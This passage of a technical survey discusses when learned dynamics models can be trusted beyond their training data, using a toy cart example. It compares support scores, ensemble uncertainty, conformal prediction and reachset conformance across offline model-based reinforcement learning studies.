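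The magnets are one unit apart, so a coordinate error of 0.01 is only 1% of that distance, yet errors as small as 0.00001 had a noticeable effect. These failures occurred within the range of the data, since the 100 training trajectories started from all over the tested region. Zhang and Cornelius also found wrong predictions for starting positions in the training set. The pendulum's basins are so intertwined that a tiny one-step error can send the bob to another magnet. A nearly correct force law may therefore give good one-step predictions in unseen regions and still be useless for predicting the final outcome.

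The title refers to a problem with standard reservoir computers, which predicted the right magnet only if they first received the true trajectory almost until the bob was trapped, when a prediction was of little use. Norton and colleagues later did better with a much larger network, trained on 100 trajectories from one basin. After 100 observations of each new trajectory, it predicted the right magnet in 67% of cases, compared with 47% for picking the magnet nearest to the bob at that point.

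### Predicting beyond a tipping point

A system can also leave the range of its training data when one of its parameters changes. At a tipping point, a small change in a parameter switches the system to a different kind of long-run behaviour, for example from rest to oscillation. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained only on one side of a tipping point to predict what happens on the other side. The paper calls this zero-shot prediction because the model receives no data from the new regime.

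They train one model on a family of systems that differ in a parameter p. Each system has its own learned number, called a feature, and every weight in the model equals a constant plus a slope times this feature, with the constants and slopes shared across systems. After training, they fit a curve to the features as a function of p, extend it to a new value of p and run the model with the resulting feature. The features can be learned without the values of p, but fitting the curve requires those values for the training systems.

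The method assumes that the rate of change has the form f₀(x) + p·f₁(x) and that p directly affects only a few of the interactions between state variables. Ordinary training does not enforce the second condition. For example, a system whose rate of change is p − x comes to rest at x = p. If training leaves a slight unnecessary dependence on p, so that the model's rate of change is p − (1 + 0.01p)x, the model comes to rest at p/(1 + 0.01p) instead. This is 0.99 instead of 1 when p = 1, but 50 instead of 100 when p = 100.

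To prevent such errors, Trede and colleagues restrict and penalise the part of the weights that varies with the feature, which pushes unnecessary dependence on it towards zero. They also use separate features for weights that affect how fast nearby trajectories converge or diverge and for weights that only shift the dynamics. They prove that a model with a single feature cannot in general get both the resting points and these rates right as p grows.

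They tested the penalty on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. The training data covered 16 values of its parameter ρ between 5 and 22.5, for which every trajectory comes to rest. Chaos begins at around ρ = 24. The unpenalised model failed at this transition, but the penalised one reproduced the chaotic behaviour well beyond it, in tests up to ρ = 35.

They tested the separate features on the Selkov system, a two-variable model of a chemical reaction. They trained on 15 values of its parameter b between 0.8 and 1.1, where the system comes to rest. Models with separate features correctly predicted that the system starts to oscillate as b falls below this range and comes to rest again at still lower values. Models with two features that both affected all the weights did not predict this correctly.

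These are successes in predicting long-run behaviour. Trede and colleagues compared the peaks and troughs of long trajectories, or their resting points, rather than the state at each moment. Both systems are small and simulated. The penalty brought no consistent further gain on the Selkov system, but the Lorenz system needed it as well as separate features. Within the Lorenz training range, the penalised and unpenalised models performed about equally well, so a test there would not have shown which one to trust beyond it.

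Trede and colleagues also calculate how far a model that predicts the next state can extrapolate in p. For example, a quantity that decays at rate p shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.1p) over a step of 0.1 time units, but a model whose weights are linear in p can only use a factor such as 1 − 0.1p. The largest term missing from this approximation is (0.1p)²/2, which is 0.005 for p = 1 and 0.5 for p = 10. If an engineer tolerates a missing term of 0.02, p can go up to 2. The engineer can calculate this limit from the learned model alone, but it is valid only if the system has the assumed form. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that a parameter may enter the equations in other ways and may affect many interactions at once.

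### What it takes to certify a prediction

Predictions outside the training data can thus be accurate, as can reinforcement-learning rollouts far from the data, but an engineer cannot certify them from the data alone. To certify the cart model at 2.9 m/s with 5 N, the engineer has to rule out the limiter, and the log is the same with or without one. The Lipschitz bound still holds if the engineer knows that the error's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 out to that speed, but this knowledge does not come from the log either. The query is 0.9 from the nearest recorded pair, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.9 m/s. A tighter bound requires knowledge of the system's form, such as a wiring diagram that shows no limiter and a drag law that others have confirmed at higher speeds.

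Predictions between the grid points also need such a limit, but the nearest record is at most 0.27 away, so even a rough limit gives a useful bound on the error. Outside the data, the same limit becomes less useful as the distance to the nearest record grows, and only a stronger assumption, such as linearity, can keep the bound small.

A test at 2.9 m/s with 5 N would distinguish the two carts, but would also add that query to the data. If the cart reached 3.26 m/s, it could still have a limiter at 3.5 m/s. A single wrong prediction would refute the assumption that the cart is linear at all speeds, but no number of correct predictions can confirm it, because higher speeds remain untested. A proof that relies on the model at 4 m/s with forces up to 5 N must therefore include the premise that no limiter acts below 4.3 m/s.

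## How closely support scores track model error in experiments

An engineer who cannot certify a prediction may still want to know how likely it is to be wrong. A support score, such as the distance to the nearest training pair, would help if large errors usually came with large scores. Experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

### Measuring error and score at the same queries

Testing a support score requires both the score and the true model error for each query. Held-out transitions provide both easily, but they come from the same distribution as the training data, so few of them lie far from that data. Queries that a planner or policy would choose are more informative, but measuring the model error for one requires putting the system in that exact state, applying that exact input and recording what happens. A simulator can be set to almost any state, whereas a real machine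 has to reach it first. The experiments below therefore rely mainly on simulated robots.

Rank correlation compares how queries are ordered by score with how they are ordered by error. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen query with a large error has a higher score than a randomly chosen query without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

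Rank correlation and AUC both depend heavily on the mix of queries. Suppose half of the cart's queries lie inside the rectangle of recorded speeds and forces, half lie far outside it, and every far query has a larger error than every near one. Suppose also that distance and error are unrelated within each half. The rank correlation over all queries is still 0.75, and distance detects the largest tenth of the errors with an AUC of 0.78. But if a planner stays inside the rectangle, distance gives no information about which of its queries have larger errors.

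### Replaying rollouts in the simulator

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six scores, all computed from an ensemble of seven networks. None of the six is a distance to the data. Each network i predicts a mean next state μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². The score that ranked errors best overall was the ensemble standard deviation s, given by

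s² = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise the networks expect, and the second is their disagreement. If two networks predict next speeds of 1.50 and 1.54 m/s for the cart, each with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s, then s² = 0.0009 + 0.0004 and s is 0.036 m/s.

Lu and colleagues took their data from D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. They used data sets from the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, recorded under policies that ranged from random to expert. In their transfer test, they trained the ensemble on one data set and measured its errors on others from the same robot.

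In a second test, Lu and colleagues measured the model errors that arise during reinforcement learning. They trained policies inside the learned model with no penalty for uncertainty and kept the five whose real return the model overestimated most. They then used these policies to generate rollouts in the model. For every step, they loaded the model's state and action into the MuJoCo simulator, computed the true next state and compared it with the model's prediction. Because the simulator started each step from the model's own state, the comparison measured the error of that step alone, without the error accumulated earlier in the rollout.

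The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared model error. It leaves out the ensemble variance, s², which performed almost identically to s.

| Score | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replayed rollouts | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replayed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two predictions | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
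| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

MOReL uses the second score, and MOPO uses the third. The last two scores compare the networks' whole predicted distributions, so they are sensitive to errors in the predicted variances. They barely tracked model error on HalfCheetah.

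If score and error roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that the query with the higher score has the larger error in about 81% of random pairs, compared with 72% for a correlation of 0.61. So on HalfCheetah, the best score tracked error noticeably less closely on rollouts from policies that exploit the model, where it matters most for planning. On Hopper, it did equally well in both tests.

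Lu and colleagues also tested how well each score detects unusually large errors in the replayed rollouts. Averaged over both robots, the ensemble standard deviation detected the largest 10% of errors with an AUC of 0.90 and the largest 1% with an AUC of 0.93. But the largest 1% are rare, so even a good detector raises many false alarms. Average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds) was 0.55 for the largest 10% and 0.25 for the largest 1%, compared with 0.10 and 0.01 for guessing.

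### Where distance and error separate

Lu and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance from each state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the training data, and tested how well the ensemble scores detect distant pairs. The ensemble standard deviation detected the most distant 10% of pairs with an AUC of 0.79, and the largest 10% of errors with an AUC of 0.90. Lu and colleagues did not report how well distance itself detects errors.

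At this threshold, the score has different AUCs for the most distant pairs and the worst predictions, so the two groups are at least partly different queries. For the top 1%, the AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.90 for distance and 0.93 for error. Very distant queries and very bad predictions may coincide more often there, though a score can also detect two separate groups equally well.

Model error and distance from the training data can diverge within a single rollout. Over 30,000 rollouts, the median error and the median distance both rose with the number of steps on almost every data set, as expected. But within a single rollout, the error came in spikes and then often fell back. In one Hopper rollout, Lu and colleagues point out a stretch where the predictions are wrong although the state-action pairs closely resemble the training data, and another where the predictions are accurate although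 the pairs are far from the data.

They also noticed that an error spike tends to come before a stretch of large distances. A cart model could produce this pattern by wrongly predicting that the speed jumps from 1 to 4 m/s in one step. The model makes this mistake at 1 m/s, close to the data. Its next query, at 4 m/s, is far from the data, but its prediction there may be accurate. In that case, a distance check would accept the wrong prediction and reject the accurate one that follows. Some of the correlation between distance and error along a rollout may therefore arise because errors move the rollout away from the data, rather than because the model is less accurate there.

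Lu and colleagues mention that deep networks can map inputs that are far apart to nearly the same internal representation. An ensemble may then give a distant query a low score because the query's representation resembles that of familiar inputs, which would be a defect. But the networks can also agree on a distant query because they have all extrapolated correctly, and then a low score is what an engineer wants.

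Their results with longer rollouts loosely fit the second explanation. They used 20-step rollouts, while the MOPO configurations they compared against used at most five steps, and they used the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty. The average score over twelve D4RL data sets rose from 34.2 to 49.0. However, they also changed the penalty, its weighting and the number of networks, so the gain does not show how accurate the longer rollouts were.

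All of these tasks are simulated and deterministic, and the networks see the full state without sensor noise. These conditions favour an ensemble, which can miss errors caused by a hidden payload or a biased speedometer. The replay is also limited because a model can predict states that the robot could never reach. Once Lu and colleagues had clipped the state values to between −10 and 10, the simulator returned a result for almost all of these states, but errors there matter less than errors on the robot's actual path.

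### COMBO's negative result

By contrast, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, found that MOPO's score, the largest predicted variance in the ensemble, failed to predict model error accurately on two tasks that require behaviour missing from the log. One is the jumping-cheetah task used to test MOPO, and the other requires a simulated four-legged ant to run at an angle of 30 degrees. For each task, they rescaled the score and the model error to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line. They ran this test to justify their own method, which doesn't estimate model error and instead lowers the estimated value of model-generated state-action pairs relative to recorded ones.

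This result conflicts less with the other experiment than it seems to, because a straight-line fit is a harder test than a rank correlation. Suppose five queries have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and errors of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The score orders the errors perfectly, so the rank correlation is 1, but the linear correlation is only 0.76. For the largest predicted variance on replayed HalfCheetah rollouts, Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.58 and a linear correlation of 0.42, which means that a straight line accounts for about 18% of the variation in the error. Someone who plotted those results with a fitted line might well have called the score a poor predictor.

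The tasks probably matter as well. Jumping takes the cheetah further from the recorded running than an ordinary running policy would, and the best score had already fallen from 0.82 to 0.61 when the queries came from policies that exploit the model. COMBO's test does not cover ensemble disagreement. Yu and colleagues extend their criticism to MOReL, which relies on disagreement, but the score they plotted uses only each network's own predicted variance.

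COMBO earned higher returns than MOPO on both tasks, 5,309 against 4,017 for the jumping cheetah and 2,777 against 2,531 for the ant. These results support COMBO as a whole, but they can't show that poor error estimates lowered MOPO's returns, because the two methods also train their value functions differently.

Later papers sometimes cite only the favourable result. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, cite Lu and colleagues when describing errors outside the data as "highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty". "Highly" is fair for the transfer test, but less so for a correlation of 0.61. The score behind both numbers adds the noise that the networks predict to their disagreement, so it is not purely epistemic. The score based on disagreement alone, the largest difference between two predictions, had correlations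 of 0.79 and 0.58.

### The right order but the wrong size

A score that ranks errors correctly can be enough for a planner that only has to choose the safer of two actions, but a proof needs the size of the error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a score for both ranking and size, using a published dynamics model of the four-legged robot ANYmal. The score is the disagreement among five predictors, which serves as a penalty on the reward. The test data were ten recorded 20-second episodes. The error here is the difference between a rollout and the recorded trajectory, so unlike the replay error, it includes all the error accumulated up to that step.

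Disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over rollouts of 100 steps. Errors tend to grow during a rollout, so the step count alone would rank them to some extent, but disagreement did better at every rollout length of eight steps or more.

The spread was far too small. If it were the correct standard deviation of a normally distributed error, 68% of the errors would be smaller than the spread, but over 100 steps only 4.6% were. Accumulated error explains only part of this gap, because the share was still only 16% after a single step from a true state. The average error after that step was 8.3 times the average spread, compared with 0.8 times for a correctly sized spread.

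Suppose the spread of the cart's ensemble were also 8.3 times smaller than the model's error. The cart model predicts speeds that are 0.03 m/s too low, so the spread would be 0.0036 m/s. If an engineer used this as the error bound ε, the proof would give a speed ceiling of 1.80 + 4 × 0.0036 ≈ 1.81 m/s, which is under the limit of 1.9 m/s, but the real cart reaches 1.92 m/s.

Singh attributes the shortfall partly to how the ensemble is built. Each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the shared part's output. The published code also feeds the average of the five predictions back into every predictor at each step, which prevents their differences from building up. When each predictor instead continued from its own predictions, the share of errors smaller than the spread rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained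 five completely separate models. Their spread was closer to the right size but still too small, though this comparison used only four independent trajectories.

Multiplying the spread by a single constant does not correct it at every rollout length, because the factor needed to reach 68% was 6.6 after one step and 31 over 100 steps. With a separate factor for each length, fitted on nine episodes and checked on the tenth, the published model came within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. Very large errors were still too common. Over 100 steps, 84% of the errors fell within twice the corrected spread, compared with 95% for a bell curve. For models that Singh retrained and checked on episodes held out from training, the correction met its target in only 72 of 180 checks.

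The study covers one robot with one gait, and nobody outside the original project knows whether the published model was trained on the same ten episodes. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect of wrongly sized spreads on a policy's performance is unknown. A penalty weight can compensate for a spread that is always too small by the same factor, which may remove some of the harm. A certified bound has no such weight, and even a spread of the right size leaves about a third of normally distributed errors outside it.

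### Evidence from unfamiliar actions

Sorting unfamiliar actions by their predicted outcomes can help a policy only if the model is of some use away from its training data. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, a reinforcement-learning method that does this sorting. DOSER adds noise to an action and has a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, reconstruct it. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, DOSER treats the action as unfamiliar and uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state. It penalises the action if that state is also unfamiliar, or if it looks less valuable than the state the best familiar action leads to. Otherwise, it gives the action a bonus.

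Wang and colleagues compared three versions on nine D4RL data sets to see what the sorting contributes. Penalising every unfamiliar action equally gave an average score of 91.6. Penalising only the actions that failed the sorting raised the average to 92.1, improving scores on six data sets and lowering them on three. Adding the bonus raised it to 93.2. This full version beat the uniform penalty on all nine data sets, but several of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

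These gains suggest that the dynamics model predicts the outcomes of some unfamiliar actions well enough to be useful. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison measures returns rather than model error, and the bonus changes how the policy learns as well as which actions the method treats as reliable. DOSER also accepts an unfamiliar action only when the predicted next state is familiar, but a model whose predictions barely depend on the action can predict a familiar state that is wrong.

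Whether a score succeeds can depend on what it is meant to detect. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent moves along a line, and an ensemble of dynamics models often gave low scores to state-action pairs outside the data. They count this as a failure because they want to detect unfamiliar pairs. But if an action just shifts the position by the chosen step, as the task's description suggests, the networks could be extrapolating the rule correctly. The low scores would then correctly indicate small model error, even though the pairs are far from the data.

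### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have an established trust rule of the same kind. A model that predicts a molecule's toxicity or biological activity from its structure often comes with an applicability domain, the set of molecules for which its developers consider the predictions reliable, commonly defined by similarity to the training molecules. Testing the rule means measuring new molecules inside and outside the domain and comparing the model's errors. A lower average error inside would justify the rule for routine screening, but it would not bound the error for any single molecule. Activity cliffs, pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different activity, can lie between neighbouring data points well inside the domain, like the cart's friction peak.

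## Support membership as a criterion for trusting a model

A score that tends to rise with model error is useful, but an engineer still has to decide what to conclude from it. The engineer could treat support membership as a certificate that every prediction inside the support is accurate, or as a requirement, and rely on no prediction outside the support. The most modest option is to treat it as one premise of an argument that also needs others.

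### A certificate of accuracy

Support membership does not guarantee that a prediction is accurate. The heavy cart hit the wall even though every speed and force on the way was in the data. A weaker claim is that membership makes a prediction likely to be accurate. Suppose a model is inaccurate, meaning its error exceeds some tolerance, at 5% of a planner's queries. A support check accepts 90% of the queries where the model is accurate and 40% of those where it is inaccurate. The table shows the results for 1,000 queries.

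| | Accurate prediction | Inaccurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated support, so accepted | 855: the planner uses a good prediction | 20: false trust, which can end in a collision or an invalid proof |
| Outside the estimated support, so rejected | 95: needless rejection, which can cost time or rule out the only workable plan | 30: the check prevents a mistake |

The check accepts 875 queries, of which 20, or 2.3%, are inaccurate. That is less than half the share before the check, and may be good enough for a single decision. But over 100 accepted steps, assuming they are independent, the chance that at least one is inaccurate is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. To lower this to 5% while still accepting 90% of the accurate queries, the check would have to accept no more than 0.9% of the inaccurate ones.

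Needless rejections also add up over a long plan. Under the same assumption, a plan of 100 accurate steps passes every check with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The planner can use only steps that pass, so it may have to take a detour or may find no plan at all.

Real steps are not independent, because successive states lie close together. In the extreme case, the predictions in a run are either all accurate or all wrong, and only 2.3% of accepted runs would contain errors. For a given machine, the true share lies between this case and the independent one, and it cannot be calculated from the acceptance rates alone.

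### How a one-step error grows

An inaccurate step does more harm if later steps enlarge its error. Let eₖ be the distance between the real state xₖ and the predicted state x̂ₖ after k steps with the same inputs. Suppose the model error is at most ε at every real state on the way, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the model with respect to the state. Adding and subtracting the model's prediction from the real state gives

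eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖f(xₖ, uₖ) − f̂(xₖ, uₖ)‖ + ‖f̂(xₖ, uₖ) − f̂(x̂ₖ, uₖ)‖ ≤ ε + L·eₖ.

Both trajectories start from the same state, so e₀ = 0, and repeating the step k times gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and L = 1.1, the error bound after 20 steps is 5.7, or 57 times the one-step error. The bound is kε, or 2.0, when L = 1, and 1.3 with the cart's L of 0.95.

This derivation requires the error bound to hold at the real states, but a planner can only check the predicted ones in advance. If the real and predicted states can be 5.7 apart, a predicted state in the middle of the data doesn't show that the real state will be near the data. The planner needs a margin at least as large as eₖ, or a feedback controller that keeps the real system close to the plan.

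Worst-case formulas of this kind are often very pessimistic. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between a policy's total discounted reward in the model and in the real system. The bound requires γ·L_f·(1 + L_π) < 1, where γ is the discount factor per step and L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. It held in all 525 simulated cases, but the median bound was about 29 times the actual difference on one benchmark and 286 times on the other.

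The cart shows one way such a bound becomes loose. The controller u = 4.8 − 2v pushes less when the cart is faster, so a speed difference shrinks by 25% at each step. But L_f is 0.95 and L_π is 2, so the bound uses a factor of L_f·(1 + L_π) = 2.85, which would nearly triple the difference at each step. The factor is too large because a Lipschitz constant limits the size of the controller's reaction but not its direction. The earlier proof used the exact closed-loop dynamics and raised the speed ceiling by only 4ε.

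### Why planners pick the errors that favour them

The 2.3% figure applies to accepted queries before a planner chooses among them. The planner compares many and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. Suppose it compares 100 accepted actions at one step, and half of the inaccurate predictions overestimate the outcome. The chance that at least one of the 100 predictions is an overestimate is 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^100, or about 68%. If the overestimates are large enough to exceed every accurate prediction, the planner will choose an overestimated action 68% of the time.

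Small errors have the same effect. If 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the model's errors in their predicted rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the plan with the highest predicted reward will seem better than it is by 2.5σ on average. With ten plans the excess is 1.5σ, and with 1,000 it is 3.2σ. The model's individual predictions are unbiased, so the excess comes entirely from selecting the highest one. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects maximising estimated rewards to this effect, known since Smith and Winkler (2006) as the optimizer's curse.

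A support check removes candidates outside the data, but the planner still searches among those that remain. When a policy is trained inside the model, the problem arises earlier. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that such a policy may no longer query the model after deployment but can retain biases from its imagined experience. A check on the model's queries therefore has to run during training.

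A verification tool checks a fixed controller, so it does not select for model errors that make the controller look better than it is. But an engineer who keeps adjusting the controller until the proof succeeds selects for them, just as the planner does. An error bound that holds at every point of a region still applies after this selection, because it covers whichever point the search reaches, but a bound on the average error or on the share of inaccurate predictions gives no such guarantee.

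### A requirement for trust

A model can be accurate where it has seen no data, as the cart on its flat track shows. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) call it common knowledge that models "are accurate only where they have seen data". Although that claim is false, there are good reasons to rely on a model only where it has seen data.

In the query at 2.9 m/s with 5 N, the engineer doesn't know whether the cart has a speed limiter. If trusting a wrong prediction is 100 times as bad as rejecting an accurate one, the engineer should rely on the model only if the probability of a limiter is below 1/101, or about 1%. The log contains no evidence about that probability. Rejecting the prediction is therefore the right decision even if the cart turns out to have no limiter, because the engineer could not have known.

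The same asymmetry appears in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, where LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024) estimate the region in which a robot's planner may use its model. They consider it more important to exclude inaccurate transitions than to include accurate ones, because the region only has to be large enough for the planner to find a plan.

This defence depends on having something safe to do after a rejection. Although rejecting a prediction is cautious, acting only on familiar predictions may not be. Suppose the cart's log contains braking forces only up to 2 N, and the cart is moving at 2 m/s with a wall 0.60 m ahead. At −2 N it needs 0.84 m to stop, so it hits the wall. At −5 N it would stop in 0.45 m, but a support rule forbids that action.

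The balance also changes when mistakes do little harm. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a repeated choice between two options that each pay out with a fixed probability. The records cover only one option, which pays out half the time. A learner with a heavy penalty on uncertainty always chose the recorded option. A learner without the penalty briefly tried the other option, then kept the better one. It did slightly worse than the cautious learner when the unrecorded option was worse, and clearly better when that option was better. A bad trial in this experiment wastes only one round out of 100, whereas a robot may not get a second attempt.

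Requiring a model's inputs to stay inside the training data is reasonable when the structure outside the data is unknown and a safe fallback exists. When there is good evidence for that structure, such as a wiring diagram that rules out a limiter, the evidence should take priority over the requirement. Otherwise the engineer rejects predictions for no benefit.

### A reason for caution with a perfect model

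In reinforcement learning, there is also a reason to stay near the data that is unrelated to model error. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned dynamics model in existing methods with the exact simulator and changed nothing else. Performance collapsed on most data sets, even though removing model errors should have improved it.

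The cause is how these methods learn values. They generate short rollouts from recorded states, then update the value of each state-action pair towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next pair. The value of a rollout's last state is used in the update before it but is not itself updated in that rollout. This is usually harmless, because the same state occurs earlier in some other rollout. But an edge-of-reach state is one that policies can reach only at the last step, so its value is never corrected.

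If three-step rollouts for the cart start at recorded speeds of at most 2 m/s, the cart can reach at most 2.40 m/s after one step, 2.78 m/s after two and 3.14 m/s after three. Speeds between 2.78 and 3.14 m/s therefore occur only at the end of a rollout. If the value function, which is untrained at these speeds, happens to assign a high value to 3.1 m/s, the policy learns to accelerate towards that speed, even though the model is the cart's exact equation. The improvement step favours actions with the highest estimated values, so it selects overestimates, and repeated updates spread them to other states.

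The table gives scores on the medium-expert data sets of the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is roughly expert performance. MOBILE is a leading method that penalises model uncertainty. With the exact simulator, this penalty and those of similar methods are zero, so the MOBILE result applies to all of them. RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose, trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates.

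| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

On the other two HalfCheetah data sets, using the exact simulator hardly changed MOBILE's score. To test their explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple task in which an agent moves in two dimensions. The same collapse occurred, and correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states prevented it, even though these made up just 0.4% of the states in training.

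Uncertainty penalties tend to be larger far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also more likely. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties correlate with disagreement among value functions, and they conclude that existing methods succeed mainly because they happen to suppress untrained values. If so, the good returns of MOPO and similar methods are weaker evidence than they first appeared that staying near the data controls model error. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models on this benchmark are highly accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

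Longer rollouts are another remedy because they give less weight to the learned value at the end. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.007 after 500. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a tradeoff in which longer rollouts reduce the bias from learned values but accumulate more model error.

Ni and colleagues let each rollout continue until ensemble disagreement exceeded a threshold taken from the recorded pairs. When they set the threshold at the highest disagreement in the data, rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps and the average score on twelve D4RL data sets was 80.1. A stricter threshold, at the 90th percentile, produced much worse policies, with an average score of 22.5 and learned values that were far too high. Caution still helped in some cases, such as one Hopper data set where adding an uncertainty penalty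 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

None of this concerns a proof about a fixed controller, which uses no learned values.

### Criteria that measure the error

Several methods measure or estimate model error more directly than a support score does, though each has gaps of its own.

| Criterion | Broken premises it can detect | Broken premises it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Support score | A query far from the data | Poor fit, abrupt changes, wrong records, hidden state |
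| Held-out residuals | Poor fit, hidden state that varies in the log | Narrow features, biased sensors, changes after recording |
| Learned precondition | Regions where the model has the wrong form | Narrow features, hidden state that stayed constant in the data |
| Conformal prediction | Poor fit, with a stated failure rate | Errors concentrated in a small region, a shift in the queries |
| Reachset conformance | Poor fit and disturbances over whole trajectories | Behaviour absent from the test trajectories |
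| Uncertainty-limited rollouts | Gaps in the data | Errors that all ensemble members share |
| Runtime residual checks | Changes after training | Errors at steps not yet taken, biased sensors |

Held-out residuals are the differences between the model's predictions and the recorded next states in transitions not used for training. If none of 299 such transitions has an error above the tolerance, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of transitions from the same distribution do. This guarantee is weak for a trajectory, since a 1% error rate gives a 63% chance of at least one inaccurate step in 100. Lowering that chance to 5% requires about 5,800 test transitions with no failures. The result also applies only to queries from the test set's distribution, and a planner's queries come from a different one.

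#### Learned preconditions

LaGrassa and colleagues use measured errors to train a Gaussian process that predicts how wrong the dynamics model will be at a given state and action. Each estimate comes with a standard deviation. At test time, the planner may use a transition only if the estimated error plus two standard deviations is below a tolerance.

In one simulated task, a robot waters a potted plant using a neural network trained in a scene without a plant, so the network's predictions don't account for the leaves. Any support score over the container positions could rate a pour through the leaves as familiar, because the training data included such positions. The measured errors, however, show that the water misses the pot. On a real robot with a simpler rule-based model, the region accepted for pouring was above the pot and below the leaves. It excluded one recorded pour for which the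 model had been accurate, because a nearby pour had a large error. Data can therefore shrink the trusted region as well as extend it.

Like the Lipschitz-dispersion bound, the estimate between recorded pours assumes that the error changes gradually. LaGrassa and colleagues warn that their method treats unobserved variables as noise, which can make the region too small. If such a variable never changed during data collection, the region is too large instead. Even an accurate classification may not help the planner. In one comparison, a precondition learned from random actions separated accurate from inaccurate transitions well, but the planner never found a route to the goal with it because too little of the data was relevant to the task.

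#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out residuals to set an error limit that holds with a guaranteed probability. In its simplest form, an engineer sorts 99 held-out residuals by size and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next query comes from the same distribution, its residual has at least a 95% chance of falling within the limit. This guarantee holds for any distribution and any model, even an inaccurate one.

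That probability is an average over queries. A limit can meet the 95% guarantee and still be wrong at every speed near the middle of the cart's narrow friction peak, which matters for the controller that holds the cart at 1 m/s. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that a better method cannot remove this weakness. If the inputs are continuous, any method that guarantees the success rate at every individual input without assumptions about the distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length. The bump between the grid points illustrates why.

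#### Reachset conformance

Verification depends on whether the model's reachable sets contain every output the real system can produce. A model whose sets do is called reachset-conformant, and if it cannot reach an unsafe output, neither can the system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this property necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from model to system, but adds that finite samples can only check it, not prove it.

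*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) keeps a given model and adds uncertainty to its initial state, inputs and equations. An optimisation then finds the smallest uncertainty that covers every recorded trajectory. If the cart model predicts speeds 0.03 m/s too low, the added uncertainty has to cover that error, so the proof for the 1.9 m/s limit correctly fails.

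The guarantee covers whole trajectories instead of single steps. In one example, a simulated pendulum is 5% longer than its model assumes, and the method has to choose five uncertainty sizes. After 500 recorded trajectories, at least 95% of new ones will conform, with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 trajectories. The experiments used ten-step trajectories, so the percentage already accounts for compounding over ten steps, but not over longer runs. If ten trajectories are chained into a 100-step run, a 5% failure rate per trajectory gives a 40% chance of at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

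The guarantee assumes that the recorded trajectories and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. If an engineer designs the tests specially, the guarantee applies to those tests and not to normal operation. It also applies to the measured quantities. Lützow and colleagues filtered the signals recorded from an industrial robot, and they point out that the guarantees then refer to the filtered signals.

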